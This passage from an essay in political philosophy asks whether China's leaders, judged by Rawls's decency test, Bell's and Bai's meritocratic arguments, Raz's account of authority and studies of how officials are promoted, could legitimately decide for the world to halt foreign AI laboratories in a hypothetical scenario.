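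Rawls gives six guidelines for Kazanistan's consultations, which make a closer comparison possible:

| In Kazanistan | In China |
|---|---|
| The government consults every group | The national consultative conference has seats for 34 sectors, including business, religion and ethnic minorities, but none for unregistered churches or independent unions |
| Everyone belongs to a group | Official organizations for workers, women and young people cover much of the population |
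| People who share a group's interests speak for it | Many delegates do belong to the group, but the Party controls who is nominated |
| Rulers weigh each group's claims and explain their decision on request | Some local officials do; national leaders have no such duty |
| Decisions follow the country's special priorities | Five-year plans publish the priorities |
| The priorities fit fair terms of cooperation that everyone can know | The constitution lists citizens' rights, but no court can strike down a law that violates them |

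China resembles Kazanistan most in its published priorities and its organization of society into groups. It differs most in how independent those groups are of the rulers and whether the rulers answer them. He and Warren also stress that officials choose the subjects for deliberation and that most deliberation is local. Residents of Wenling can debate the city's road budget, but they could not put a plan to stop foreign AI laboratories on the agenda.

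### The treatment of dissent

China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and assembly and gives citizens the right to criticize any state organ or official. Its criminal law also punishes inciting subversion of state power, with up to five years in prison for ordinary offenders and more for ringleaders. The legal activist Xu Zhiyong published an essay urging Xi Jinping to step down, and in April 2023 a court sentenced him to 14 years for subversion. In November 2024 a Hong Kong court sentenced 45 opposition figures to between four and ten years over an unofficial primary election.

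Beijing could answer, in Rawls's own terms, that dissent must stay within the society's idea of the common good, and that Party leadership is part of that idea in China. Shang worries about this gap in Rawls's account. But even a narrow right of dissent requires the government to answer critics on the merits rather than imprison them.

Protest in China still sometimes changes policy. In November 2022, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns, and within two weeks the government dropped most restrictions. Police tracked down and detained some protesters. The leadership evidently noticed the discontent, but it treated the protest as a danger to contain, whereas Kazanistan's ministers would have had to answer it in an assembly.

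### Decent in the future, or an outlaw now

Some philosophers think that China could become decent without becoming liberal. In *Decent Democratic Centralism*, Angle (2005) argues that a reformed version of democratic centralism might be legitimate by the standards of both Chinese political theory and Rawlsian decency. Democratic centralism is the principle on which China officially organizes its government. Members debate a question before the decision and then carry the decision out, and lower bodies obey higher ones. Angle's argument depends on the reforms, which have become less likely since he wrote. Baogang He and Mark Warren report that Xi reversed much of the liberalization of earlier decades and put more pressure on dissidents and universities, even as local consultation continued. They think this consultation is more likely to stabilize authoritarian rule than to lead to democracy,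 though they don't rule out democratization.

In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), Joseph Chan argues that rulers have authority only to the extent that they serve the people's well-being and the people willingly accept them. A Confucian government of this kind would promote a particular view of the good life, which makes it illiberal in Rawls's sense. It could still honor human rights, respect other peoples and help burdened societies, while rejecting any duty to equalize wealth across the world. China could therefore meet Rawls's rules without copying the West. But Chan's proposal includes an elected chamber, so it is far from China's present system.

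On current evidence, China comes closer to an outlaw state. Rawls applies the term even to states that threaten no neighbor, if their policy is to violate the human rights of a minority. If the UN human rights office is right about Xinjiang, China met that description at least in the late 2010s, even leaving aside the Philippines and Taiwan. Defenders of China could fairly reply that a single label poorly describes a country of 1.4 billion people, especially one with its record of reducing poverty. But the label applies to the regime, not the population. Even in wartime, Rawls holds an outlaw state's leaders responsible, not its civilians. Chinese citizens therefore keep their claim to a say in the future of AI, even if their government has a poor claim to speak for them.

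### What passing the test would earn

If this verdict is wrong, or if China reforms and passes the test, liberal peoples would owe it toleration. For Rawls, this requires them to give up sanctions aimed at changing its institutions and to recognize it as an equal member of the Society of Peoples. In return, China would owe other peoples reasons for its conduct that they could accept from their own point of view.

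Equal membership gives a people no authority over the other members, just as an immigrant who becomes a citizen gains a vote but no right to govern the neighbors. Rawls distinguishes how a people treats its own members from how it treats other peoples. Even if every group in China had approved after long debate, Beijing would infringe the independence of the British and South Korean peoples if it stopped the laboratories in London and Seoul. It would also break the duty not to intervene and bind those peoples by a decision to which they were not parties. In Kazanistan, Rawls's example of a people that passes his test, only Muslims influence foreign policy. A people can therefore pass while consulting much of its own population very little on a decision of this kind.

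His criterion of reciprocity leads to the same result. A people that proposes a rule must think it reasonable for others to accept it, not only for itself to propose it. The rule behind the test case is roughly that whoever takes the lead in AI may stop everyone else. Neither Chinese leaders nor Americans would accept that rule from the other's government. In the thought experiment, a representative doesn't know whether her people has the lead, and at most one of about 190 countries can end up with the monopoly.

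A representative who feared a catastrophe might still prefer a monopoly in unknown hands to a race that kills everyone, but those are not her only choices. Rawls expects the representatives to set up joint organizations, and to accept unequal contributions and roles in them where this serves everyone. A joint body with the power to halt dangerous projects could end the race as well as a monopoly could, and every people would take part in it. The representative would have reason to prefer the monopoly only if there were no time to build such a body, and that emergency would excuse only the first weeks of control.

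Appealing to the benefit of humanity as a whole doesn't help either, because Rawls thinks no people would agree to a principle that lets gains for others outweigh the hardships imposed on itself. Wenar's principle of legitimacy also applies, because permanent control over who may build advanced AI is coercive power over people everywhere. That control would need institutions that all those people could accept, and Chinese institutions, even decent ones, would be acceptable at most to people in China.

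Rawls imagines a future world of federations alongside institutions, such as the United Nations, that can speak for all societies. These institutions would not be a world government, which he expects would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil wars. He has in mind the UN as it ideally might be, and the actual UN is some way from that ideal. In October 2022 its Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even holding a debate on Xinjiang, and both China and the United States can veto any Security Council resolution.

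Rawls's scheme also has a gap, because only liberal and decent peoples have representatives in his thought experiment. A burdened society therefore has no part in choosing the rules. If Nigeria is burdened, the schoolteacher in Lagos has no representative. Liberal and decent peoples owe her country help in governing itself, and they could hardly meet that duty while permanently deciding for it who may develop AI.

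### The same rule for liberal peoples

This reasoning applies to any acting government, not only China's. The duty not to intervene also binds liberal peoples, and Rawls says that a liberal society that goes to war for wealth or power becomes an outlaw state itself. He lists elected governments that his own country, the United States, helped overthrow, those of Allende in Chile, Arbenz in Guatemala and Mossadegh in Iran, and notes that some would add the Sandinistas in Nicaragua. He blames economic interests that worked through the government without the public's knowledge, and says that appeals to national security made the deception easier. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that American support for the Nicaraguan rebels had broken international law. The United States rejected the judgment, much as China later rejected the ruling on the South China Sea.

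An American president who approved the plan in the test case as a covert operation would be using the same method and could make the same appeal. He would probably have a better claim than Xi to speak for his own people, though Rawls sets high standards for democracies too. Rawls thinks public funding of elections and basic health care for everyone are among the conditions that keep democracies just and peaceful, and the United States does not fully provide either.

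The best argument for the American version comes from Rawls's view that, as long as outlaw states exist, liberal and decent peoples need to keep some nuclear weapons to deter them and to make sure they don't acquire and use their own. An American official could say the same about advanced AI. If China is an aggressive outlaw state and its leaders would use such a system against others, preventing them from building one might be self-defense. Both conditions are open to dispute, and Rawls would still want the well-ordered peoples to work out a common policy. But even if the argument justifies stopping the laboratories in Beijing and Hangzhou, it gives the president no reason to stop those in London and Seoul.

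## The argument that rulers chosen for ability may decide for others

Rawls would have refused equal membership to a king who governed very well but consulted nobody. Daniel Bell gives priority to rulers' ability in *The China Model* (2015), his defense of political meritocracy. The book is mainly about how China should govern itself, but part of its argument concerns people who are affected by a government they have no vote in choosing. If that part is sound, able rulers might have a claim to decide for the schoolteacher in Lagos.

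### The case against one person, one vote

Bell judges elections by their results. Some philosophers value the vote for its own sake, but he thinks this won't persuade people in East Asia, where surveys find that citizens value democracy mainly for what it delivers. Bell (2018), in *Introduction to The China Model*, lists four faults of elections:

- Irrational or selfish majorities can oppress minorities and choose bad policies.
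- Small groups with economic power can block changes that would benefit everyone else.
- Voters put their own needs ahead of those of nonvoters whom the policies affect, such as foreigners and future generations.
- Competition for votes can worsen social conflict and disadvantage people who would rather settle it harmoniously.

Huang (2018) replies in *A Critical Discussion of Daniel A. Bell's Political Meritocracy* that Bell's own concessions weaken this list. Bell accepts that most democracies have constitutional protections for minorities, that income inequality is about as bad in China as in the United States, and that Canada does much better at limiting the influence of money. The objection about nonvoters is harder to answer, because no national electorate gives foreigners abroad a vote.

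Bell assumes that one-party rule in China is not about to collapse, that its meritocratic side is partly good, and that reform could improve it. He doesn't claim that meritocracy always produces better results than democracy.

### Three levels of government

The model has three levels, with democracy at the bottom, experimentation in the middle and meritocracy at the top. Villagers know the candidates and understand the issues, so they can elect their own leaders. Cities and provinces try out policies, and the central government extends the ones that work. At the top, where problems are complex and mistakes do serious harm, the Party selects leaders who have passed examinations and then performed well in lower posts. For decades the Party judged performance mostly by economic growth.

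Bell wants this selection to test for intellectual ability, social skills and virtue. He proposes better examinations, more women in leadership, and reviews by colleagues, who are well placed to notice whether an official wants to serve the public. Bell (2017), in *Assessing China's Political System*, recounts how Li Yuanchao, then head of the Party's Organization Department, said the department chose its secretary general. Candidates went through nominations, written and oral examinations, and inspections of their record and character. Twelve ministers then voted, and the winner needed eight votes.

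Bell thinks elections for the top posts would ruin this system because a candidate with no political experience could win, as Donald Trump did in 2016, and because elected leaders spend time on fundraising and think mainly about the next election. Bell (2018), in *Vertical Democratic Meritocracy in China*, adds that a small country can get by with a bad government, but severe mistakes at the top of a large and powerful one "may well be the end of the world". He asks his critics to explain why elected leaders would handle climate change and dangerous AI better.

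### People without a vote

Bell's criticism that elected leaders neglect nonvoters is the part of his case that could support standing beyond China's borders. Many American voters would reward a president who stopped every foreign AI laboratory to secure their country's lead. Chinese leaders don't face that pressure from voters, so they have more room to consider people elsewhere.

Leaders who needn't please voters have more room to consider outsiders, but they may still favor their party, their families or their nation. Bell himself lists nationalism, along with performance and meritocracy, among the present regime's sources of legitimacy, and a government that relies on nationalism has reason to put foreigners second. Huang objects that undemocratic states also promote national feeling, and that neglect of outsiders is a common problem in an age of nation-states.

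Bell's proposed remedies don't help foreigners either. He suggests a government office to represent future generations, and cites Singapore, whose president can veto policies that would harm them. Both would mainly protect the country's own future citizens. Singaporeans elect the president, and the veto would not help a Malaysian harmed by a decision in Singapore.

The evidence on climate change is mixed. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, while China has stayed in. China also installs more wind and solar power than any other country, and its cheap solar panels have helped people in other countries. But it emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, and more per person than the European Union. Its leaders also had domestic reasons to act, such as reducing smog and building a profitable export industry, so the benefit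 to outsiders may be a by-product.

The Chinese system also selects mostly for skill at domestic government. Before he led the country, Xi Jinping ran the provinces of Fujian and Zhejiang, and an official in such a post is supposed to advance by producing results there. Even if promotions always followed performance, which is a question for statistical studies, the system would reward officials for serving the people under them. Some of the resulting ability would be useful to everyone, since an experienced leader may be more patient and better at telling a sound technical forecast from a bad one. But to judge what is good for a schoolteacher in Lagos, he would also need to know what she wants and fears, and nothing in his career would have required him to find out.

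Bell also says that a meritocratic standard may not suit societies that don't share the meritocratic ideal. He gives four reasons for judging China by that standard: the country is very large, its meritocratic tradition is more than two thousand years old, the ideal has guided reform for decades, and surveys show that the public supports it. Only the first might matter to outsiders, since large countries affect them more. The other three give a Nigerian no reason to accept rule by Chinese officials.

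### Confucian arguments beyond China

Tongdong Bai, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a more general case in *Against Political Equality* (2019). He starts from Mencius, a Confucian thinker of the fourth century BCE, who held that everyone is born with the beginnings of compassion and could become virtuous. Few people fully develop this potential, so Bai thinks equal potential doesn't justify equal political power. In his view, government should serve the people, and their satisfaction shows whether it does, but they are often poor judges of which policies would satisfy them. Like Bell, he complains that elections neglect foreigners and future generations.

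Bai would keep the rule of law, basic liberties and local elections, and at the national level combine an elected house with a second house of people selected for ability and virtue. China today has no such arrangement, and Bai thinks Bell gives its government too much credit. He holds that, in foreign affairs, a state may put its own people first, since compassion naturally starts with those nearby, but that it also has duties to outsiders. These duties can sometimes override another state's sovereignty, such as when that state's rulers tyrannize their people.

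Mencius discussed such a case when the state of Qi invaded its neighbor Yan, which was in chaos. A minister of Qi had asked him beforehand whether Yan might be attacked, and he had said yes. When someone later asked whether he had encouraged the invasion, he replied that a murderer may be put to death, but only by the chief judge. In the same way, he said, only an agent of Heaven had the right to punish Yan, and Qi was no better than Yan. After the conquest he advised the king of Qi to consult the people of Yan, give them a new ruler and withdraw. The king stayed, and Yan rebelled.

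This fits the test case closely. Perhaps somebody should stop a laboratory that endangers everyone, but a company that has been racing against it is a poor choice of judge. Mencius also required the rescuer to consult the people he had rescued and then leave, but the actor in the test case keeps control.

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, goes further in *The Tianxia System* (2005). Tianxia, "all under heaven", means the world as a single political unit with nobody outside it. Zhao argues that in existing international politics, nations bargain from their own points of view, so nobody is responsible for the whole. His model is the Zhou dynasty, which came to power around 1046 BCE. The Zhou were a small people who, in Zhao's account, held many others together by making membership more attractive than resistance. Zhao thinks a ruler of all under heaven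 also needs the people's hearts, meaning their real support, but he doubts that voting is the best way to measure it.

Even if nobody counts as a foreigner, a government that claims to rule the whole world has to show that it speaks for everyone in it, just as a national government has to show that it speaks for its own people. The Chinese leadership has no better evidence of support in Lagos than the American president has.

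William Callahan, in *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008), replies that the theory could serve Chinese hegemony by reviving the hierarchy of the old empire, in which other peoples were expected to become more like the center. Zhao says his system would belong to the whole world and not to China. But a world without outsiders leaves no place for a people who would rather not join, and the Zhou themselves took power by conquest. The official slogan of a shared future for mankind is similarly inclusive, so readers abroad have some reason to ask who would be in charge.

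Bell's later work also covers relations between states. In *From China's "Political Meritocracy" to "Just Hierarchy"*, Mushkat (2021) follows his argument into *Just Hierarchy* (2020), which he wrote with Wang Pei, and finds it conceptually problematic and short of factual support. Bell and Wang think a strong state may lead weaker ones if both sides benefit, and ideally if each learns to see things from the other's point of view. The actor in the test case might meet the first condition but could hardly meet the second, since it takes control before anyone else knows of the plan.

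### Raz's account of authority

The best general form of the argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was neither a Confucian nor a defender of one-party rule. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authority exists to serve the people under it and that its orders should rest on reasons those people already have. The normal way to show that an authority is legitimate is to show that people would act better on those reasons by following its orders than by relying on their own judgment. Its orders then replace that judgment instead of being one more consideration to weigh. A hiker in fog, for instance, has good reason to get down the mountain alive, and she will do better by obeying the guide than by judging each turn for herself.

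On this account, authority can cover some matters and people but not others. The guide has none over the hiker's finances, and perhaps none over another hiker who knows the mountain better. Raz later added that the matter must be one where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself, and that people must be able to find out whether the authority is legitimate.

Suppose that the actor in the test case orders a researcher in London to stop. For Beijing's approval to give the order legitimate authority over her, all of the following would have to be true:

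- The order rests on reasons she already has. She has a reason not to help cause a catastrophe, but none to protect the lead of a company in Hangzhou.
- She would act better on those reasons by obeying Beijing than by using her own judgment, which might tell her to follow some other body.
- Getting the answer right matters more here than deciding for herself, or than deciding together with her fellow citizens.
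- She can reasonably find out that these conditions hold.
- They continue to hold for as long as the control lasts.

The same would have to be true for everyone else who receives the order. Even if the leaders in Beijing are very able, the condition about her own judgment is hard to meet. Suppose they judge such matters correctly 80 percent of the time, while each of seven other governments does so only 70 percent of the time. If the seven make their mistakes independently and decide by majority, they will be right about 87 percent of the time (the sum of C(7,k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(7−k) for k from 4 to 7), so the researcher would do better to follow them. The example shows that being the best single judge isn't enough, though it doesn't prove that a joint body is always wiser. The seven governments' advantage shrinks if they share the same mistakes, and it disappears if all of them rely on one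 faulty forecast.

Ability might still justify a narrower authority. If Chinese scientists discovered that a certain way of training AI systems makes the systems dangerous, a London laboratory that couldn't check the result might have good reason to follow the scientists' instructions. The scientists' authority would cover the training method, come from their knowledge, and not need the Standing Committee's approval.

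Raz's argument is also hard to apply because the actor in the test case can make the laboratories unable to work without ordering anyone to do anything. Raz distinguished authority from justified force with the example of people who have a dangerous disease. Someone who knocks them out and locks them up may be protecting the public, but isn't exercising authority over them. The schoolteacher in Lagos, who isn't building anything, has no order to consider. Raz's argument would therefore apply best to a version of the plan in which the actor publishes a rule and its reasons and asks people to follow it.

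### Knowing better and being the boss

The philosopher David Estlund divides the case for rule by experts into three claims: that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better than others which those are, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. He accepts the first two but rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy, because being right does not by itself give someone authority over others.

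Stephen Darwall brings a similar objection against Raz. A person might save much more for retirement by obeying a financial expert than by following her own plans. She would be foolish to ignore the expert, but the expert has no right to her obedience, and she wouldn't wrong the expert by refusing. Raz's defenders can answer that some reasons are duties to other people. Someone who endangers others does wrong them by ignoring good instructions, and AI developers are closer to this case than to the saver's. That is a good argument that the developers must stop, but it leaves open who may make them stop.

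Estlund accepts that authority can sometimes arise without consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help with the injured. The passenger hasn't agreed to obey, but Estlund thinks she is bound as if she had, because it would be wrong to refuse. A defender of the test case could say the same of anyone who objects to the halt. But the attendant's authority ends when the injured are safe, and the passenger has no reasonable alternative to propose. A government in London or Lagos could, if time allowed, refuse Beijing's control and propose the kind of joint body that Rawls's peoples would prefer.

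Estlund also warns that a group chosen for its knowledge may share an unnoticed bias, and that the harm from this bias could outweigh the benefit of its knowledge. The Politburo that the Party chose in 2022 had 24 members, all of them Chinese men who belonged to the Party. Bell's proposal to promote more women would make the group less uniform, but he doesn't propose to include foreigners.

### Nathan's charge that Bell's China is imaginary

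The argument also requires leaders to have the merit that Bell describes. In ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model*, Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that Bell describes an imaginary China as part of a Western debate about liberalism. Personal connections, corruption and factional fighting also decide who rises in the real China. Nathan adds that Bell compares existing democracies with what a meritocracy might become, so the faults of elections look permanent while those of the Chinese system look like mistakes in carrying it out.

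Bell worries that rulers selected for merit may abuse their position. Nathan's most important objection is that abuse depends mainly on whether anyone can check them. Huang goes further and says that in a bad system abler rulers are likely to do more harm. This applies directly to the test case, where the actor's whole aim is to make itself impossible to challenge. Bell had counted collective leadership and term limits among China's safeguards. By 2018, when the limit on presidential terms ended, he was calling recent developments "not encouraging", though he noted that elected leaders in Hungary, Turkey and the United States had abused their power too.

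In ChinaFile's *A Response to Andrew Nathan*, Bell mainly replies that merit is a matter of degree. He concedes a large gap between ideal and reality, but he thinks it hard to deny that education, examinations and performance count for more than they did under Mao. He adds that without more transparency nobody outside can say with confidence how meritocratic the system is. This is a fair answer to a critic who says the system has no merit in it, but it damages the argument in the test case, because the researcher in London can't find out whether the leaders have the ability on which their authority over her would rest.

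The historian Timothy Garton Ash raised the same doubt about Li Yuanchao's account of the secretary general's selection. In ChinaFile's *Can the China Model Succeed?* (2015), the transcript of a New York debate, he says that studies of the Party, and even its own books, show that factions, patronage and corruption play a large part in such appointments. Bell later answered such research by suggesting that loyalty and patronage may be signs that meritocracy works well, since senior officials need allies to get things done. That may be true of some officials. But if appointments by examination and by patronage both count as evidence of merit, it is hard to see what would count against a claim of meritocracy.

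Nathan also objects that political questions often have no right answer for able people to find. Bell replies that some decisions are still better than others, and that leaders should at least avoid disasters over climate change or the invasion of other countries. In the test case, Bell's point applies to whether a planned AI system would escape control, since that question has an answer and a better-informed leader is more likely to find it. Nathan's objection applies once the danger has passed and someone must decide who may use the technology, on what terms, and who should share the profits. People's interests conflict over those questions, and selection by examination gives a leader no special right to settle them.

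It also matters which leaders would decide. According to Li (2026), in *China's Anti-corruption Calls for Reform*, Bell is deeply disappointed in the past decade's leadership and now places his hopes in later generations. The present leaders would decide on any plan that reached Beijing soon.

### The referendum

Bell does not think merit alone can make a government legitimate. People outside the ruling group have no part in choosing it, and he expects that nationalism and economic performance won't satisfy them forever. In *The China Model* he therefore proposes a referendum in which Chinese voters would decide whether to approve a more open meritocracy, with more freedom of speech and association but no elections for top leaders and no organizations that challenge Party rule. A yes vote would give the Party a mandate for perhaps fifty years, long enough to train a generation of leaders,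 though Bell later mentioned thirty.

The philosopher Luigi Caranti objected that the wording of the question left unclear what a no vote would mean. Bell's precedent was Chile's 1988 referendum, in which voters rejected another term for the dictator Augusto Pinochet and so brought back elections. Bell conceded that a Chinese ballot might need to state that alternative, and that the Party would be unlikely to allow it. Brexit then made him less confident in referendums. He noted that British voters with the least contact with Europeans were more likely to vote to leave, and suggested that Chinese voters might first have to pass a multiple-choice test on the political options, set by independent experts.

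A test of this kind would weaken the consent that the referendum is supposed to provide, since it would exclude some of the people who most need to be convinced. His Brexit example also suggests that if British voters ignored the interests of Europeans, giving Europeans a say would have been a better remedy than testing the British.

A fair referendum with a large majority would give the Party a much better claim to speak for Chinese citizens than it has now, but it would show only that they accept their government. If able rulers need their own people's consent, they need foreigners' consent at least as much before deciding for them, and nobody proposes to hold the vote in other countries, such as Nigeria. A fifty-year mandate would also be an odd basis for an irreversible act, which would bind people long after the mandate expired.

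### Merit in a democracy

The argument from ability applies to democracies as well as authoritarian states. A democracy could create a commission on advanced AI, choose its members by examination and record, and protect them from dismissal for political reasons, much as many countries do with central banks. The commission might know as much as any Chinese body, and courts, legislators and reporters could check its work. On merit, it would have at least as good a claim to decide for others as the Chinese body, but people in Lagos would still not have chosen any of its members.

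A democracy could make a stronger case on ability than the American version of the test case does. The president approves the plan, and winning an election doesn't show that he understands AI. Bell's criticism applies here, and a Chinese leader who has run two provinces may well be the more experienced administrator. Neither man is likely to know as much about the system as the people who built it. If ability gave anyone the right to decide for the world, the company's own engineers might have the best claim, and they wouldn't need a government's approval.

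## Studies of how Chinese officials are promoted and how they perform

Bell's case for rule by able officials depends on the Party promoting them. Most researchers who have tested this ask whether the leaders of fast-growing provinces, cities and counties rise faster than their peers. Growth is a convenient measure because local leaders have wide discretion over economic policy and the government publishes growth figures every year. Each province has two leaders, a Party secretary and a lower-ranking governor, and Beijing decides the next post for both.

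### Growth and promotion in the provinces

In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) studied top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Li and Zhou took this as evidence that Beijing uses its control over careers to encourage growth. Their data come from the first years of market reform, when the leadership badly needed growth and could easily see who was delivering it.

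In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) studied officials at a higher level, the members of the Central Committee, from which the Politburo is drawn. The Party doesn't publish a full ranking of the committee, but it lists alternate members in order of the votes they received, and Politburo members outrank the rest. Shih and colleagues combined these partial rankings with a new database of members' careers. They found no evidence that strong economic growth earned members a higher rank at any Party congress since the reforms began. Ties to top leaders, education and provincial revenue collection all mattered substantially.

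Education is a kind of merit, so ability counts for something in these results. Revenue is harder to classify, because collecting taxes takes competence but helps the treasury whether or not it helps taxpayers. Shih and colleagues conclude that promotions served the immediate needs of the regime and its leaders. That is a poor sign for a schoolteacher in Lagos, whose needs are further from the leadership's than a Chinese taxpayer's.

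The growth figures are also unreliable, because they may affect the careers of the officials who report them. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that officials there had faked fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. Some leaders who seem to have been promoted for their results may have inflated them.

*Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao 2024) covers provincial officials from 1978 to 2020, including Xi's first eight years in power. Economic performance did not improve their chances of promotion, but having worked with central leaders did. Su and Tao explain that leaders need trustworthy followers to survive political struggles, and often accept less competent people to get them.

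In December 2013 the Party's Organization Department told its offices to stop judging officials by economic growth alone. Since then, a provincial secretary could have earned promotion on merit by cleaning up the air or reducing poverty, even without a high growth rate. For the Xi years, the study is therefore better evidence against promotion for growth than against promotion for ability of any kind.

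### When connections help able officials

Connections and ability can both matter for promotion. In *Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014) used the published careers of provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009. They counted a leader as connected if he had once worked in the same branch of the Party or government at the same time as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. The average promotion rate was 7 percent. A one-standard-deviation increase in growth raised the chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones. Weak performers were seldom promoted, whatever their connections.

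Jia and colleagues explain this with a simple model. The top leaders get a benefit R from holding office and a further benefit ηa from having an able colleague, where a is his ability and η is the weight they give to it. They get both only if they stay in power, so their expected benefit from promoting someone is p(R + ηa), where p is their chance of staying in power. That chance is higher if the new colleague is loyal to them. They can't observe ability, so they estimate it from growth. Good growth counts for more in a connected candidate because the leaders are more likely to still be in office to benefit from his talent. The data fit this account, since the pattern was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron and so less of a rival.

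The model helps explain how a system full of patronage could still produce competent leaders. Among officials who ran provinces more than once, those whose provinces grew quickly the first time tended to do well the second time too, and this was just as true of officials with political connections.

The same formula shows when leaders will choose a loyal candidate over a more able one. Suppose that η is 1 and the leaders are choosing between a loyal candidate with an ability of 3, who gives them a 95 percent chance of staying in power, and an outsider with an ability of 7, who gives them a 70 percent chance.

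| Value of holding office (R) | Expected benefit from the loyal candidate | Expected benefit from the able outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 50.4 | 39.9 |

In the model, the leaders choose the loyalist over the outsider only when office is worth a lot. Permanent control over advanced AI would make office in Beijing much more valuable. If the model is right, success in the test case would give the leaders more reason to choose loyal colleagues, just when they needed the most capable people to run the system. An American president faces the same temptation when he chooses advisers, but the Senate must confirm his cabinet and he can be elected only twice.

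### From the county to the Standing Committee

In *Does Performance Matter?*, Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) compared Party secretaries and heads of government appointed between 1999 and 2007 in provinces, prefectures (the level below the province, which includes most large cities) and counties. Economic performance counted for more at the lower levels, even after allowing for officials' connections. Landry and colleagues think the Party does this on purpose, because it can safely reward a county chief who is no threat to the leadership, while a provincial secretary might soon join the top leaders and become a rival. Several earlier studies of city mayors had left out connections and reached mixed results, according to *Do networks or performance impact the promotion of Chinese officials?*

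This is one reason results for counties may not carry over to the handful of people who would approve the plan in the test case. Another is that officials are harder to compare near the top. China has about 2,800 counties, many of them similar enough for a superior to see which chiefs are doing well. A superior cannot compare the Party's chief ideologist with the head of its discipline commission in the same way. Researchers also have trouble making comparisons at this level. SCCEI's *Experience vs. Connections*, a Stanford research brief, describes data on 1,598 Central Committee members from 1982 to 2017. Only about forty people sat on the Standing Committee in those years, which is too few to separate the effect of ability from that of connections.

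The Central Committee formally elects the Politburo, but Fisman and Shi note that in practice the Politburo itself seems to have the decisive role in choosing its members. Fisman, Shi and two co-authors found that candidates who shared a hometown or college with a sitting Politburo member were 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to join it than others from the same city or college. One explanation is that members of the same faction compete with one another. Connections through work and connections through background may therefore have opposite effects, which makes "patronage" too simple a description of the system.

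Francois, Trebbi and a co-author found that belonging to a faction gives officials a substantial advantage in promotion, but that factions are systematically balanced against one another at different levels of the hierarchy. That balance would have been useful in the test case, because a member of a rival faction has reason to look for faults in the general secretary's plan. The Standing Committee chosen in October 2022 has little such balance. Three of its members had worked for Xi in the provinces or Shanghai: Li Qiang, now the premier, ran his office in Zhejiang, Cai Qi worked under him in Fujian and Zhejiang, and Ding Xuexiang worked for him in Shanghai.

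Defenders of the system can answer that anyone who reaches the Standing Committee has already passed several rounds of selection. Even if the last round is mostly about loyalty, the earlier ones should have removed the least able. Li Qiang, for example, had governed Jiangsu and Shanghai, two of China's richest places, and had a good reputation with business. This is a reasonable argument for basic competence, but it is weaker evidence of good judgment about risks that no province has faced.

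ChinaFile's *A New Book Praises China's Governance Model, But Overlooks Its Politics*, a review of Bell's book, is more skeptical. It notes that, by Bell's own account, the Party has largely stopped using examinations to assess officials. It also describes the August 2015 explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, which killed 173 people. One of the owners, the son of a former local police chief, said he had used his connections to get permits quickly. The warehouse reportedly held more than 70 times the approved amount of sodium cyanide. The review cautions that some of the lapses may have been due to poor enforcement rather than corruption. Either would be dangerous in the test case, where the Standing Committee would have to rely on lower officials' reports on the safety of the company's system.

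### Term limits and purges

On March 11, 2018, the National People's Congress abolished the presidential term limit, which dated from the 1982 constitution and allowed two consecutive five-year terms. The limit had never applied to the two more powerful posts, general secretary of the Party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, but it had supported an expectation that one person would give up all three after about ten years. Hu Jintao did so in 2012 and 2013. Xi began a third term as general secretary in October 2022 and as president in March 2023. To drop a failed policy, a leader who stays in office has to admit that he was wrong, since he cannot blame a predecessor as a new leader can.

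Since 2023 the leadership has also removed many of the people it had recently promoted:

- In July 2023 Qin Gang lost his post as foreign minister after seven months.
- In October 2023 Li Shangfu lost his post as defense minister, also after seven months. The Party expelled him and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, for bribery in June 2024.
- In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers. Besides He Weidong, they included Miao Hua, who had supervised the armed forces' political work and with it many of their promotions.
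- In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer in the country, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

These cases involve five of the six officers who joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in October 2022. If the charges are true, the Party gave its highest military posts to corrupt men whom the system's checks had missed for decades. If the charges are pretexts, they were brought for political reasons. Either way, the cases don't suggest that the Party reliably selects for ability and virtue.

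The investigations behind the purges are secret, so nobody outside can tell which mistakes the Party found, though a defender could say that the purges show it correcting them. The officers who remain also have less reason to tell Xi anything unwelcome, such as that a plan to disable foreign laboratories might start a war. President Trump's dismissal of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Charles Q. Brown, in February 2025 may also discourage candor, though Brown faced no charges and kept his freedom.

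### The one-child policy

How well the leadership decides matters more than how it is chosen, and two large decisions show how it finds and corrects mistakes. The first was the one-child policy. *Just One Child* (2008), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, describes how Song Jian, a missile scientist, applied the mathematics of control theory to China's population. His team calculated that if women went on having three children each, the population would exceed 4 billion within a century. The apparent precision of the forecast impressed the leadership, and on September 25, 1980, the Central Committee published an open letter asking couples to have only one child.

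The forecast depended on an assumption that was already out of date. Under an earlier, milder campaign, fertility had fallen from almost six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial Party school, said in 1979 that the country could meet its goals if couples had two children, spaced some years apart, but he lost the argument. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilizations, many of them forced.

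Liang did get permission to test his idea. From 1985, couples in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, could have two children if they married late and waited between births. The county's population then grew more slowly than the country's. This was the kind of local trial that Bell praises, and it worked, but the central government kept the stricter rule for another thirty years.

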